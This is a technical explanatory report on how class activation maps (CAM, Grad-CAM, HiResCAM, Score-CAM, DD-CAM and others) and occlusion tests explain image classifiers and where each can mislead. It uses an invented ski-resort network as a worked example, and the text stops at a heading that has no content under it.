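# Class activation maps and input perturbation for explaining image classifiers, compared with the analysis of internal units

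## Image regions, internal units and the questions they answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label, such as "ski resort" or "airfield". For years the standard design was the convolutional neural network, which learns visual features from labelled examples instead of using features that engineers write by hand. Transformers, a newer design, have replaced it in some uses. A trained network contains millions of learned numbers, and reading through them does not explain why a particular photograph received its label. The network may have labelled a ski resort correctly because of the snow, a chairlift, or a logo in the corner that happens to appear on many ski photographs, and the label would be the same in each case.

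Researchers therefore study networks after training. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a chapter of course notes, divides the early work into two branches. One branch measures how strongly the output depends on each part of the input. It usually produces a saliency map, a grid of importance values over the image for one prediction, mostly drawn as a heat map. An analyst can compute such a map from the network's last internal layer (a class activation map) or by covering patches of the image and recording how the output changes (occlusion). The other branch looks for meaning in single components inside the network. Network dissection, for example, labels a component with the visual concept that best matches its activity.

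### From pixels to a class score

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of learned weights. The network places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write this as f = max(w·x, 0), where x is the patch and w the filter's weights. The result is the filter's activation at that position. Repeating the operation at every position gives a grid of activations called a feature map. Each later layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the layer before it.

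Here, a unit is one such filter applied at every position of the image. Researchers also call it a "channel", "filter" or "neuron". Each unit produces one feature map per image. VGG-16, a much-studied network, has 13 convolutional layers. Bau, Zhu and colleagues examined a version that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). Its input is 224 by 224 pixels. Pooling steps between the layers merge neighbouring activations, shrinking the grid to 14 by 14 in the last convolutional stage. That stage has 512 units, so a single photograph produces about 100,000 activations there.

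Each activation depends on a limited region of the image, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the width of this region as a sum. The sum starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers (the stride is the step by which a filter moves). Two layers with filters three pixels wide and a stride of one give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 pixels. If a pooling step has halved the grid, a further layer with the same filters adds four pixels instead of two. By the end of the network, the receptive field is 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50, a deeper network from 2015. On an image 224 pixels wide, an activation near the middle of VGG-16's final grid can depend on almost the entire picture.

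The pixels in a receptive field do not all influence the activation equally. A pixel near the centre can affect it along many paths through the network, and one near the edge along very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian curve. They also found that the region with non-negligible influence, the effective receptive field, grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. Their proofs rest on simplified networks, but their measurements on trained networks are consistent with them. In a network for segmenting street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide and the effective one about 150 after training. Methods that read a location off a feature map can therefore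 use the position of a strong activation as a coarse guide to the part of the image that produced it.

To turn a network's final feature maps into a decision, Lin and colleagues proposed global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions and passes on only that average. In their design, each class had its own feature map. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this simpler method had an error rate of 10.41%, compared with 10.88% for the better of two conventional methods.

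Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, kept the pooling and added a layer of weights after it, so that every class can draw on every unit. Write f(k, x, y) for the activation of unit k at position (x, y), and w(k, c) for the weight of unit k for class c. Then:

- the pooled value of unit k is F(k) = Σ f(k, x, y), summed over all positions;
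- the class score is S(c) = Σ w(k, c) F(k), summed over all units.

Zhou and colleagues sum over positions, whereas the pooling layer averages over them, but on a grid of fixed size the two differ only by a constant factor. They also set the constant normally added to each class score to zero, because it had little or no effect on classification. The original VGG-16 ends differently, with three fully connected layers after the last convolution, so its class score is not a simple weighted sum of feature maps.

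The class score, also called the logit, can be any number. A final operation, the softmax, converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to one: P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(j)), where the sum runs over all classes j. Measuring the effect of a change to the image can give different results for the score and the probability. Suppose two classes have scores 3 and 1, which gives the first a probability of 0.88. If the change lowers the second score to −1, the probability of the first class rises to 0.98, although its own score stays the same. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the class score to generate an image that strongly expresses one class, because an optimizer that maximizes the probability can raise it by lowering the scores of the other classes.

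The last tool is the gradient, which is the collection of derivatives of a class score with respect to each pixel. Each derivative measures how fast the score changes as that pixel changes by a very small amount. Simonyan and colleagues explain the gradient's use through a linear model. If the score were S = w·I + b, with I the image as a list of pixel values, the size of each entry in w would give the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose w is the gradient at that image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. The approximation holds only for small changes, so the gradient may badly predict the effect of covering a quarter of the photograph with a grey square. Several kinds of class activation map use derivatives with respect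 to activations inside the network.

### Where the evidence lies and what the network detects

Bau and colleagues write that saliency methods address "where" a network looks when it makes a decision, whereas their own work addresses "what" it is looking for, and why. In literal terms, the first question is which regions of a given image a class score depends on, and the second is which visual patterns the network's units respond to.

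Knowing which region of an image influenced a prediction can leave open which features the network used there. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) describe three portraits that a network sorted into different age groups. The saliency maps for all three mark the region around the eyes, but the researchers attribute the predictions to different features. These were large irises and round eyes for the group aged 3 to 7, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for 25 to 32, and heavy wrinkles, tear sacs and a large nose for those over 60.

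Their second case is a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered, or how important they were compared with the feathers. The location is also not very informative, because the maps for other birds almost always mark the head or upper body too.

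*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, generalises this complaint into the hypothesis that importance maps are inherently limited because they leave people to guess which features the model used. The limit is inherent in what a heat map contains, but how much it matters in practice depends on the image. The guess is fairly safe if the marked region contains only a printed logo, but unreliable if it contains an animal's head, where colours, textures and outlines all occupy the same few pixels.

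When a classifier makes a mistake, a heat map can show which region of the image contributed to the wrong label without showing which feature of that region was responsible. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which presents a method for measuring how much a chosen concept contributes to a class score, includes a photograph of an ox that a network labelled "dalmatian". The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. A heat map over the animal's flank would be consistent with the network using the spots, the outline of the body or the texture of the coat, and someone who wants to repair the classifier needs to know which of these it used.

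### One prediction or the whole model

A second distinction, separate from the first, is between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one prediction for one image, while a global explanation describes what the model has learned, usually from its behaviour over a whole dataset. Achtibat and colleagues associate local methods with "where" and global methods with "what", and this pairing holds for the best-known techniques. A saliency map describes one image, while network dissection compares a unit with labelled regions in thousands of images.

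This pairing is customary in the field, but other combinations exist. One can ask "what" about a single image by finding out which units were active in it and how much each contributed to the score. Achtibat and colleagues do this with Concept Relevance Propagation, their method for splitting one saliency map into separate maps for separate units. For the woodpecker, the ordinary map had highlighted the head. The split showed that a dotted texture contributed most, and that the units for dots mapped mainly to the torso. Presumably a pattern spread thinly over a large area can add up to more than a small bright spot, although the spot is easier to notice on a heat map. The researchers named these concepts by looking at example images, which they acknowledge is subjective.

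Findings about a single image and findings about a whole dataset cannot safely be inferred from each other. Bau lists as one disadvantage of occlusion that it analyses one image at a time and yields nothing that generalizes beyond that image. A map centred on snow in one ski photograph is therefore weak evidence about the next. Similarly, a unit that responds reliably to snow across a dataset may be inactive in a particular photograph, or active there with almost no influence on the class in question. Achtibat and colleagues point out that global methods reveal at most the features a model *can* use, not how it combines them for a particular image.

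### A small worked example

A network with 100,000 final activations is too large to work through by hand, so the invented network below has twelve. Its subject comes from a real case. Bau and colleagues removed single units from their scene classifier, and the four whose removal most impaired recognition of the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

The last convolutional layer of the invented network has a grid of two by two positions and three units. For one photograph the activations, and the weights that connect the units to the class "ski resort", are these:

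| Unit | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right | Weight for "ski resort" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Tree | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Water | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The class score for "ski resort" is the weighted sum over all units and positions, with no added constant, and equals 8. The only other class scores 2 regardless of any change to the image or the units. The network therefore labels the photograph "ski resort". Keeping the other class's score fixed is a simplification, since in a real network a change to the image would normally change the scores of all classes.

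The unit names are also assumptions. A unit in a real network has only an index number, so calling it a snow unit is a claim that needs evidence. The four positions stand for the four quarters of the photograph, although a real activation also depends on pixels outside its quarter.

To explain a real classifier's output, the analyst first produces a map for the class in question, then covers or alters regions of the image to test their effect, and checks whether the map reflects the trained model at all. The analyst next labels the internal units and removes them to measure how much worse the classifier recognizes the class. The analyst can then compare the evidence from regions and units on the same image, and use both to find a fault in the classifier.

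## Making a class activation map

A class activation map (CAM) shows how much each position in a layer's feature maps contributed to a class score. To make one, the analyst weights each unit's feature map by the unit's importance to the class and adds up the weighted maps position by position. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods. In this report's notation, their common form is L(p) = h(Σₖ α(k) f(k, p)), where α(k) is the weight of unit k, f(k, p) is the unit's activation at position p, and h usually replaces negative values with zero. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain the weights.

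### Rearranging the class score

The original method, by Zhou and colleagues, works for networks that end with global average pooling and a single layer of weights. Their class score, written in one line, is

S(c) = Σₖ w(k, c) Σₚ f(k, p).

Addition gives the same total in either order, so one can combine the units at each position before summing over positions:

S(c) = Σₚ Σₖ w(k, c) f(k, p).

The inner sum is now one number per position, and the grid of these numbers is the class activation map, M(c, p) = Σₖ w(k, c) f(k, p). Its values add up exactly to the class score.

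For the ski photograph, the weighted activations and their sums are:

| Position | Snow | Tree | Water | Map value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Upper right | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Lower left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Lower right | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

The lower half of the photograph accounts for 7.5 of the 8 points. The upper right quarter has a value of −1, so it counts against "ski resort". The map shows only this total, not the 1 point for snow and the −2 points for water that make it up.

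Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, describes the same identity with the steps reversed. Applying the final layer separately at every position gives each position its own score for every class, and averaging these local scores gives the image's class scores. A small object can have little effect on the average. Karjauv tested this on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ResNet-50 labelled only 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% the correct class had the highest local score in at least one cell of the grid. The second test is much easier to pass because a single cell is enough, but the result suggests that some of the evidence was present before the averaging.

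The map has the same resolution as the feature maps. On VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid, each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in the image. Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the image's size, which smooths its outlines but adds no detail. To draw a box around the object, they keep every point above 20% of the map's maximum, select the largest connected region and take the smallest box that contains it. In the ski example, the threshold is 0.8. Three of the photograph's four quarters are above it, so the smallest box around them is the entire photograph, including the quarter with the negative value.

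### Replacing the weights with gradients

In a network with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG-16, no single weight connects a unit to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, solved this problem with the gradient. They calculate how fast the class score changes with each activation of a unit, and average these derivatives over all Z positions of its feature map:

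α(k, c) = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂S(c)/∂f(k, p).

The average serves as the unit's weight. The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero:

L(c, p) = ReLU(Σₖ α(k, c) f(k, p)).

The method needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it doesn't require retraining. It also works for outputs other than class scores, such as a word in an image caption, as long as the output has a gradient.

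For a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the same result as CAM apart from the ReLU. The class score of such a network contains each activation multiplied by w(k, c)/Z, so the derivative is w(k, c)/Z at every position, and so is the average. The factor 1/Z is the same for all units and disappears when the analyst rescales the map for display. The invented network adds up activations instead of averaging them, so its derivatives equal the weights 1, 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is again 1.5, −1, 4 and 3.5.

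The ReLU then turns this into 1.5, 0, 4 and 3.5, which add up to 9, although the class score is 8. The upper right quarter now appears to contain no evidence, even though it held evidence against the class.

### Early localization results

Researchers first judged these maps largely by how well they located objects. The ImageNet localization benchmark, ILSVRC, requires a method to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Zhou and colleagues trained their networks on labels without boxes. Their best top-5 test error, which allows five guesses, was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for AlexNet, an older network trained with boxes.

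The gap is small, but the comparison favours CAM because its 37.1% error came from GoogLeNet, a stronger network than AlexNet, and from a hand-made rule that drew several boxes for the most likely classes. With the plain 20% rule, the error was 42.9%. GoogLeNet trained with boxes had an error of 26.7%.

CAM also required changes to the networks. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer and pooling, and trained the modified networks further. They reported a typical drop in classification performance of 1–2%, which roughly matches the increase in top-5 error for VGG and GoogLeNet. Top-1 error rose more, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. AlexNet's top-1 error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and fell to 44.9% only after they added two more convolutional layers.

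Grad-CAM removed this drawback by working on the unmodified network. On VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues measured a top-1 localization error of 56.51% for Grad-CAM, compared with 57.20% for CAM on the modified network. CAM had the lower top-5 error, at 45.14% compared with 46.41%, so the two methods were about equally good at drawing boxes. The networks differed more clearly in classification, with a top-1 error of 30.38% for the unmodified network and 33.40% for the modified one. This trade-off matters less today because many later networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, already end with pooling and one layer of weights.

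### Choices that change the map

Grad-CAM can produce different maps for the same network and photograph, depending partly on which layer is used. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet and found that localization got steadily worse in earlier layers, whose units respond to small local patterns. The last convolutional layer has the most class-specific units but a coarse grid. A segmentation network they trained using Grad-CAM maps missed thin objects such as bicycles, possibly because the maps' resolution was only 14 by 14.

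Zhou and colleagues found that a finer grid improved localization. GoogLeNet's top-5 localization error was 49.34% with its usual 7 by 7 grid and 43.00% in their 14 by 14 version, even though that version classified images less accurately. The versions also differed in other ways, so resolution may not explain the whole gain. LayerCAM, a later method that Eshghi and colleagues describe, recovers finer detail from earlier layers by using the positive gradients at individual positions instead of one average per unit.

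The analyst must also choose a class, which need not be the one the network predicted. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues' map for "dome" marked the round upper part, and their map for "palace" marked the flat lower part. If a classifier confuses two similar classes, it can be more useful to explain why one score is higher than the other. Finer-CAM, another method in Eshghi and colleagues' review, does this.

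Grad-CAM differentiates the class score. Differentiating the class probability instead gives P(c) [∂S(c) − Σⱼ P(j) ∂S(j)], which subtracts the average effect on all classes, weighted by their probabilities, so the map shows what favours the class over its rivals. In the ski example, the rival's score is fixed and P(c) is about 0.9975, so every gradient shrinks by a factor of about 400 and the shape of the map stays the same. When a real network is this confident, the gradients of the probability can become too small to be useful.

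In Selvaraju and colleagues' tests, the ReLU lowered the top-1 localization error from 74.98% to 59.65%, in a simpler evaluation that used one crop per image. They suggest that negative values mark regions belonging to other classes, which would make the bounding box less accurate. For someone who wants to know why a score is low, however, these regions may be the most interesting part of the map. Other changes can also improve the boxes while making the map a worse explanation. Taking the absolute value of each derivative lowered the error to 58.19%, although it discards the difference between units that support the class and units that oppose it.

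The last step before display is normalization, which usually subtracts the map's minimum from every value and divides by the difference between maximum and minimum. The Grad-CAM map of the ski photograph becomes 0.375, 0, 1 and 0.875. Without the ReLU, the same formula gives 0.5, 0, 1 and 0.9, and zero then means the strongest evidence against the class rather than no positive evidence.

Suppose a second photograph produces activations one tenth as large. The "ski resort" score is only 0.8 and the rival class wins with 2, but the normalized map for "ski resort" is identical to the first one. Bright red therefore marks only the strongest region within a single map. Anyone comparing photographs should print the class score beside each map or use one scale for all of them.

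### When averaging the gradient fails

Grad-CAM gives each unit a single weight for the entire image. This is harmless if the network treats all positions alike, as it does with global average pooling. Other networks pass the last feature maps to a final layer with a separate weight for each unit at each position. In these networks, snow at the bottom of a photograph can raise the score while snow at the top lowers it, and a single weight can't capture both effects.

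For example, a unit in such a network might have gradients of 0, −2, 2 and 0 at the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right, and activations of 0, 0, 3 and 0 at the same positions. The unit adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the class score, all of it from the lower left. But its gradients average 0, so Grad-CAM gives it a weight of 0, and the map is empty if no other unit is active.

The opposite error is also possible, where the brightest quarter of the map contributed nothing to the score. Suppose the gradient is 4 at the lower left and 0 elsewhere, and the activations are 5 at the upper right and 1 at the lower left. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM produces a map with 5 at the upper right, where the gradient is 0, and 1 at the lower left.

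Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the units:

L(c, p) = Σₖ [∂S(c)/∂f(k, p)] f(k, p).

In the two examples, HiResCAM gives 6 and 4 at the lower left and 0 elsewhere. If the network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolution, the gradients are simply that layer's weights, and each product of gradient and activation is a term in the class score. The values in the map therefore add up to the score, apart from any constant. Draelos and Carin use this to prove that HiResCAM marks only positions that the network used.

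The guarantee applies only to the last convolutional layer of such networks. With global average pooling, as in a standard ResNet, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM all give the same map before any ReLU. With several fully connected layers, as in the original VGG-16, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has a guarantee. HiResCAM's practical advantage is therefore limited to a fairly narrow group of networks, and Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling to compare the methods. The proof also concerns positions in the feature maps, where each activation still depends on a large region of the photograph.

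On PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with outlined objects in 20 classes, the distance between HiResCAM's maps and the terms of the class score was zero, as it must be by construction. Grad-CAM's distance was above zero for every class in both networks.

They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's marked area to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlined objects. On the ResNet variant, their mean intersection over union (the shared area divided by the total area of map and object) was 31.8%, compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. This is compatible with the proof, because a map that spreads beyond the evidence can cover more of an object. On chest CT scans, the same spreading made a network appear to detect lung abnormalities from the heart and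 the body wall, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

### Weighting units by running the network again

Since a gradient describes only very small changes, some methods instead measure the effect of showing or removing a unit's entire contribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, use each feature map as a mask for the image. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Enlarge a unit's feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to values between 0 and 1.
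2. Multiply the image by this mask, so that only the regions where the unit was active remain visible.
3. Run the network on the masked image and record how far the output for the class rises above its value for a baseline image.
4. Repeat this for every unit, turn the results into weights, and combine the original feature maps with a ReLU as in Grad-CAM.

With the 512 units of VGG-16, one map takes more than 500 forward passes. Wang and colleagues justify this computation by arguing that gradients can vanish where a function is flat, and that a large gradient weight does not guarantee a large effect. In one of their examples, the feature map with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, raised the class output less than two maps with weights of 0.027 and 0.021 did.

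The Score-CAM paper tested the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by using each map to choose which half of the image's pixels to remove. The output for the class fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. The difference is real, but the test favors Score-CAM, which also chooses its weights by masking the image and reading the output.

The choice between score and probability also affects Score-CAM. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, Wang and colleagues' "cat" map marked both animals when they used raw scores and only the cat when they used values after a softmax. Their description is somewhat ambiguous, because the text defines the output as a class probability, while the pseudocode takes the class score and applies a softmax across the units. Anyone who reproduces Score-CAM should state which version they used.

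*Poly-CAM* (2022), which produces finer maps, extends the masking. It measures how much the class probability rises when only a unit's region is visible, how much it falls when that region is hidden, and the sum of both. The rise and the fall can differ if the image contains the same evidence twice, since hiding one copy may then have little effect.

Ablation-CAM, by Desai and colleagues, leaves the image unchanged. *FD-CAM* (2022) describes the method as switching off one feature map at a time and using the change in the class score as that unit's weight. In the ski example, switching off snow lowers the score by 8, switching off tree lowers it by 2, and switching off water raises it by 2. Dividing by the original score of 8 gives weights of 1, 0.25 and −0.25, which produce a map of 0.75, 0.5, 4 and 3.25.

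The upper right quarter is now slightly positive, although its exact contribution is −1. This happens because the drop in score already reflects how active the unit was across the image. Multiplying the drop by the feature map counts the activation twice, which favours units with a large total activation, such as the snow unit. For networks with pooling and one final layer, the original CAM is exact and needs less computation.

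### Searching for a minimal set of units

All of these methods combine every unit in the layer. Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, instead look for a small set of units that is enough to preserve the network's decision. Their algorithm comes from delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to cut a long input down to the part that makes a program crash. DD-CAM treats the predicted class as the outcome to preserve:

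1. Divide the units into two groups.
2. Set the activations of one group to zero and run the rest of the network. If the predicted class stays the same, discard the group and start again with the units that remain.
3. If no group can go, divide the units into smaller groups, down to single units.
4. Stop when the removal of any single remaining unit would change the prediction.

The researchers call the resulting set 1-minimal. There may be several 1-minimal sets, and the one the algorithm finds may not be the smallest. The class activation map then combines the remaining feature maps, each weighted by how much the class score falls when its unit alone is removed from the set.

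If the units contribute independently, as they do with pooling and one final layer, DD-CAM tests each unit only once. In the ski example, removing snow leaves a score of 0, below the rival's 2, so DD-CAM keeps snow. Removing tree leaves 6, and removing water as well leaves 8, so it drops both. The final map is therefore the snow unit's feature map, with values 0, 1, 4 and 3. It leaves out the trees, although they contributed 2 points, because DD-CAM marks only enough evidence for the decision. CAM would include them, since it marks all the evidence that went into the score.

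The single pass can fail to produce a 1-minimal set if some units count against the class, although Khadka and colleagues state that it guarantees one. Suppose three units contribute 3, 3 and −2 to the class score, and the rival class scores 2. Removing either positive unit would leave 1, so the algorithm keeps both. It then discards the negative unit, which raises the score to 6. Either remaining unit could now be removed, because the other's 3 is still more than 2, but the pass is over. Repeating the pass until nothing changes would fix the problem.

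The researchers compared DD-CAM with seven other methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. Their main summary measure, ADCC, runs from 0 to 1. It is higher for maps that preserve the network's confidence in the class when used to mask the image, remain consistent, and cover little of the image. The researchers give running times without a unit, so only the ratios are informative.

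| Method | One final layer: ADCC | Time | Several final layers: ADCC | Time | Transformers: ADCC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 0.809 | 1.54 | 0.787 | 1.83 | 0.799 | 1.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.801 | 0.02 | 0.744 | 0.01 | 0.172 | 0.04 |
| Score-CAM | 0.794 | 1.65 | 0.774 | 1.21 | 0.810 | 4.09 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.780 | 1.55 | 0.751 | 1.20 | 0.439 | 6.93 |

On convolutional networks with one final layer, DD-CAM took about 64 times as long as Grad-CAM for a gain of 0.008. Grad-CAM's map divides the class score exactly on these networks, apart from the ReLU, so the gain cannot mean that DD-CAM describes the calculation more accurately. The case for DD-CAM is stronger if the analyst wants a compact map.

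In a separate test on 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's maps overlapped only modestly with the regions that radiologists had marked, with an intersection over union of 0.263. This was still higher than Grad-CAM's 0.060 and the 0.181 reached by the best of the other methods.

### Maps for vision transformers

A standard vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. With patches of that size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14 patch tokens. Many models add a class token, which belongs to no patch, and the final layer calculates the class scores from it. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each token with information from the others. An analyst can arrange the patch tokens in their original grid and treat each entry in the list as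 a unit, but the result means the same as a class activation map only in some models.

Some transformers average their patch tokens instead of using a class token. The derivation of CAM holds exactly for these models, but a token's position doesn't reliably indicate where the evidence is in the image. Karjauv examined two such models, Swin and MaxViT, on ImageNet photographs with boxes around the objects. At least one cell outside the boxes had the correct class as its local prediction in 89.2% of the images for Swin and 90.3% for MaxViT, compared with only 34.5% to 55.3% for three convolutional networks. When Karjauv covered the objects, the rates for the two transformers fell to 35.8% and 37.9%. Much of the apparent evidence in the background had evidently come from the object through self-attention.

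For models with a class token, a common shortcut is to apply the final layer to each patch token, although training never applied the layer to patch tokens. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) measured how often the resulting scores were higher on average on the object than on the background. They were higher in 98.4% of images for ViT-B/16, a standard model, but in only 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, a model of similar design, and 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimization method. The figure was below 23% for all the CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions.

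In such a model, the map for an elephant marks the surroundings and leaves the elephant dark, so an analyst could easily conclude that the model relies on the background. The inverted classifiers also performed well, so poor accuracy does not explain the inversion. Schaffer and colleagues also prove that, for a small transformer, infinitely many weight settings implement the same optimal classification rule, some with normal maps and some with inverted ones. A correct prediction therefore does not guarantee a meaningful patch map, and the analyst has to check each model.

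Grad-CAM can be applied to a vision transformer in many ways. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six places within each transformer layer where an analyst could take the "feature maps". The weights can come from the gradients of the class token or from the average gradient of the patch tokens. Across all layers, these options give well over 100 possible maps for one image and one ViT-B/16. Some maps highlight the object and others highlight its surroundings. Maps from the final layer can be almost blank, because only the class token goes to the classifier, so the patch tokens at that point no longer affect the score.

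Even so, many papers don't describe their method carefully. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to transformers, Wall and colleagues found that 101 cited only work on convolutional networks. Just 26 justified the transfer or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted the method to transformers. Grad-CAM's low score of 0.172 in the DD-CAM comparison might have been different with another layer or another kind of weight.

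Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch influenced the output, so it doesn't require choosing feature maps. It uses no information about the class, so every class gets the same map. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (Kibria and Lafond, 2026) used it together with a gradient-weighted version, which does depend on the class. Each photograph in that study showed a single labelled bird, so the plain version was still informative about where the model attended. In a photograph with both a dog and a cat, the plain version would not separate the evidence for the two classes.

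DD-CAM can search for a minimal set of patch tokens instead of units. It removes patch tokens from the input to the last transformer block and always keeps the class token. By then the class token has gathered information from the patches in all earlier blocks. A patch that DD-CAM discards may therefore have been essential in an earlier block, and the map shows only which patches the last block still needed.

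## Testing an image region by covering or altering it

Occlusion tests a region of the image more directly than a class activation map does, because the analyst covers the region and measures the change in the output. Other perturbation methods blur the region, add noise or insert generated content. The content that replaces the original pixels is called the fill. In its basic form, the test requires only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works for a convolutional network, a transformer or a commercial service that returns only probabilities.

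### Sliding a grey square across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether a classifier recognizes the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They covered one part of the image after another with a grey square and recorded the output. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the original image and record the output for the class.
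2. Cover a square patch in one corner with grey and run the network again.
3. Subtract the new output from the original one. The difference is the importance of that patch.
4. Move the patch by a fixed step, the stride, and repeat until it has passed over the whole image.
5. Arrange the differences in a grid and enlarge it to the size of the image.

For an image 224 pixels wide, a patch of 32 pixels and a stride of 8, the patch has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions across and 25 down. One map takes 625 forward passes, plus one for the original image, so occlusion is far slower than Grad-CAM.

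Zeiler and Fergus drew two maps for each photograph. The first plots the probability of the correct class for every position of the square, so low values mark the important regions. The second plots the most probable label and so shows, unlike the first, which class replaces the correct one when the square hides the evidence for it. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions but became "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and not the ball.

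In the second photograph, the probability depended most on a car's wheel. The third contained several objects, including human faces, but the output was sensitive to the dog. Bau writes that before this study it was far from clear that a dog classifier might focus on such a small portion of an image. The three photographs illustrate the method well but are too few to show how often classifiers rely on the object itself.

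### The ski photograph with one quarter covered

In the invented network, suppose a patch sets the activations of all three units to zero at exactly one grid position. The score for "ski resort" starts at 8, and the rival class's score stays at 2.

| Covered part | Score | Drop in score | Probability | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | | 0.998 | |
| Upper left | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.989 | 0.009 |
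| Upper right | 9 | −1 | 0.999 | −0.002 |
| Lower left | 4 | 4 | 0.881 | 0.117 |
| Lower right | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.924 | 0.073 |
| Both lower quarters | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.182 | 0.815 |

Covering each quarter in turn lowers the score by exactly that quarter's value in the class activation map, because the score is a sum over positions and the patch is assumed to remove only one term. On a real photograph, a patch also changes activations at neighbouring positions, and its fill produces activations of its own.

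Suppose the grey fill looks a little like snow and excites the snow unit to 1. Covering the lower left then removes 4 points and adds 1, so the score falls by only 3. Each of the other drops is also 1 point lower, making the four drops 0.5, −2, 3 and 2.5. Occlusion measures the difference between the effects of a region's content and the fill on the score. If the fill excited the snow unit to 3, the quarter with the trees would appear to count against "ski resort", although it contributes 1.5 points.

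The probabilities have a different problem, saturation. Before anything is covered, "ski resort" leads by 6 points and the softmax is almost flat, so much of the lead has to disappear before the probability changes noticeably. Covering the lower left removes half of the class score but lowers the probability by only 0.117. Covering both lower quarters lowers it by 0.815, more than four times the sum of the two separate drops. Either quarter alone is enough to keep the label, so a test that covers one patch at a time largely misses this redundant evidence.

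Switching to class scores solves the problem here, but in a real network the class score can also depend on redundant regions. For example, a score might count only the strongest snow activation in the photograph, which is 4 at the lower left, followed by 3 at the lower right and 1 at the upper right. Covering the lower left would lower the score by 1, covering the lower right would not change it, and covering both would lower it by 3. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives the example of a face, where hiding one eye or the mouth may barely affect the prediction while hiding both changes it substantially.

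When two objects count as evidence only together, covering them one at a time overstates their combined effect. If a class score rises by 4 points only when snow and a chairlift are both visible, covering either one lowers the score by 4. The separate drops add up to 8, although the two objects together added only 4, and the map doesn't show that each object raises the score only when the other is visible.

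### Patch size, stride, output and fill

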